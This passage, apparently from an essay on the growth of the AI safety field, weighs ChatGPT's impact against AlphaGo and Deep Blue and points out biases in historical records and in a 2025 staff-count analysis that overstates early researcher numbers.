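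ChatGPT was also a much larger shock than AlphaGo. Millions of people used ChatGPT for their own work, while most of those who heard about AlphaGo had never played Go. The larger response to ChatGPT is therefore consistent with a purely demand-side explanation, in which money made no difference.

Problems with the records could bias the comparison in either direction. Organisations that opened in 2023 have websites and staff pages and appear in grant databases. A discussion group that Deep Blue inspired in 1997 and that broke up a year later would probably have left no trace, so the early results may look less productive than they were.

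The staff estimates have the opposite fault, because *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* assumes that each organisation has always had its current number of staff. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, about six years before the company had a safety group. Its estimate for the whole field in 2015 is about 50 people. A reader who remembered that year guessed 30 at most, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high.
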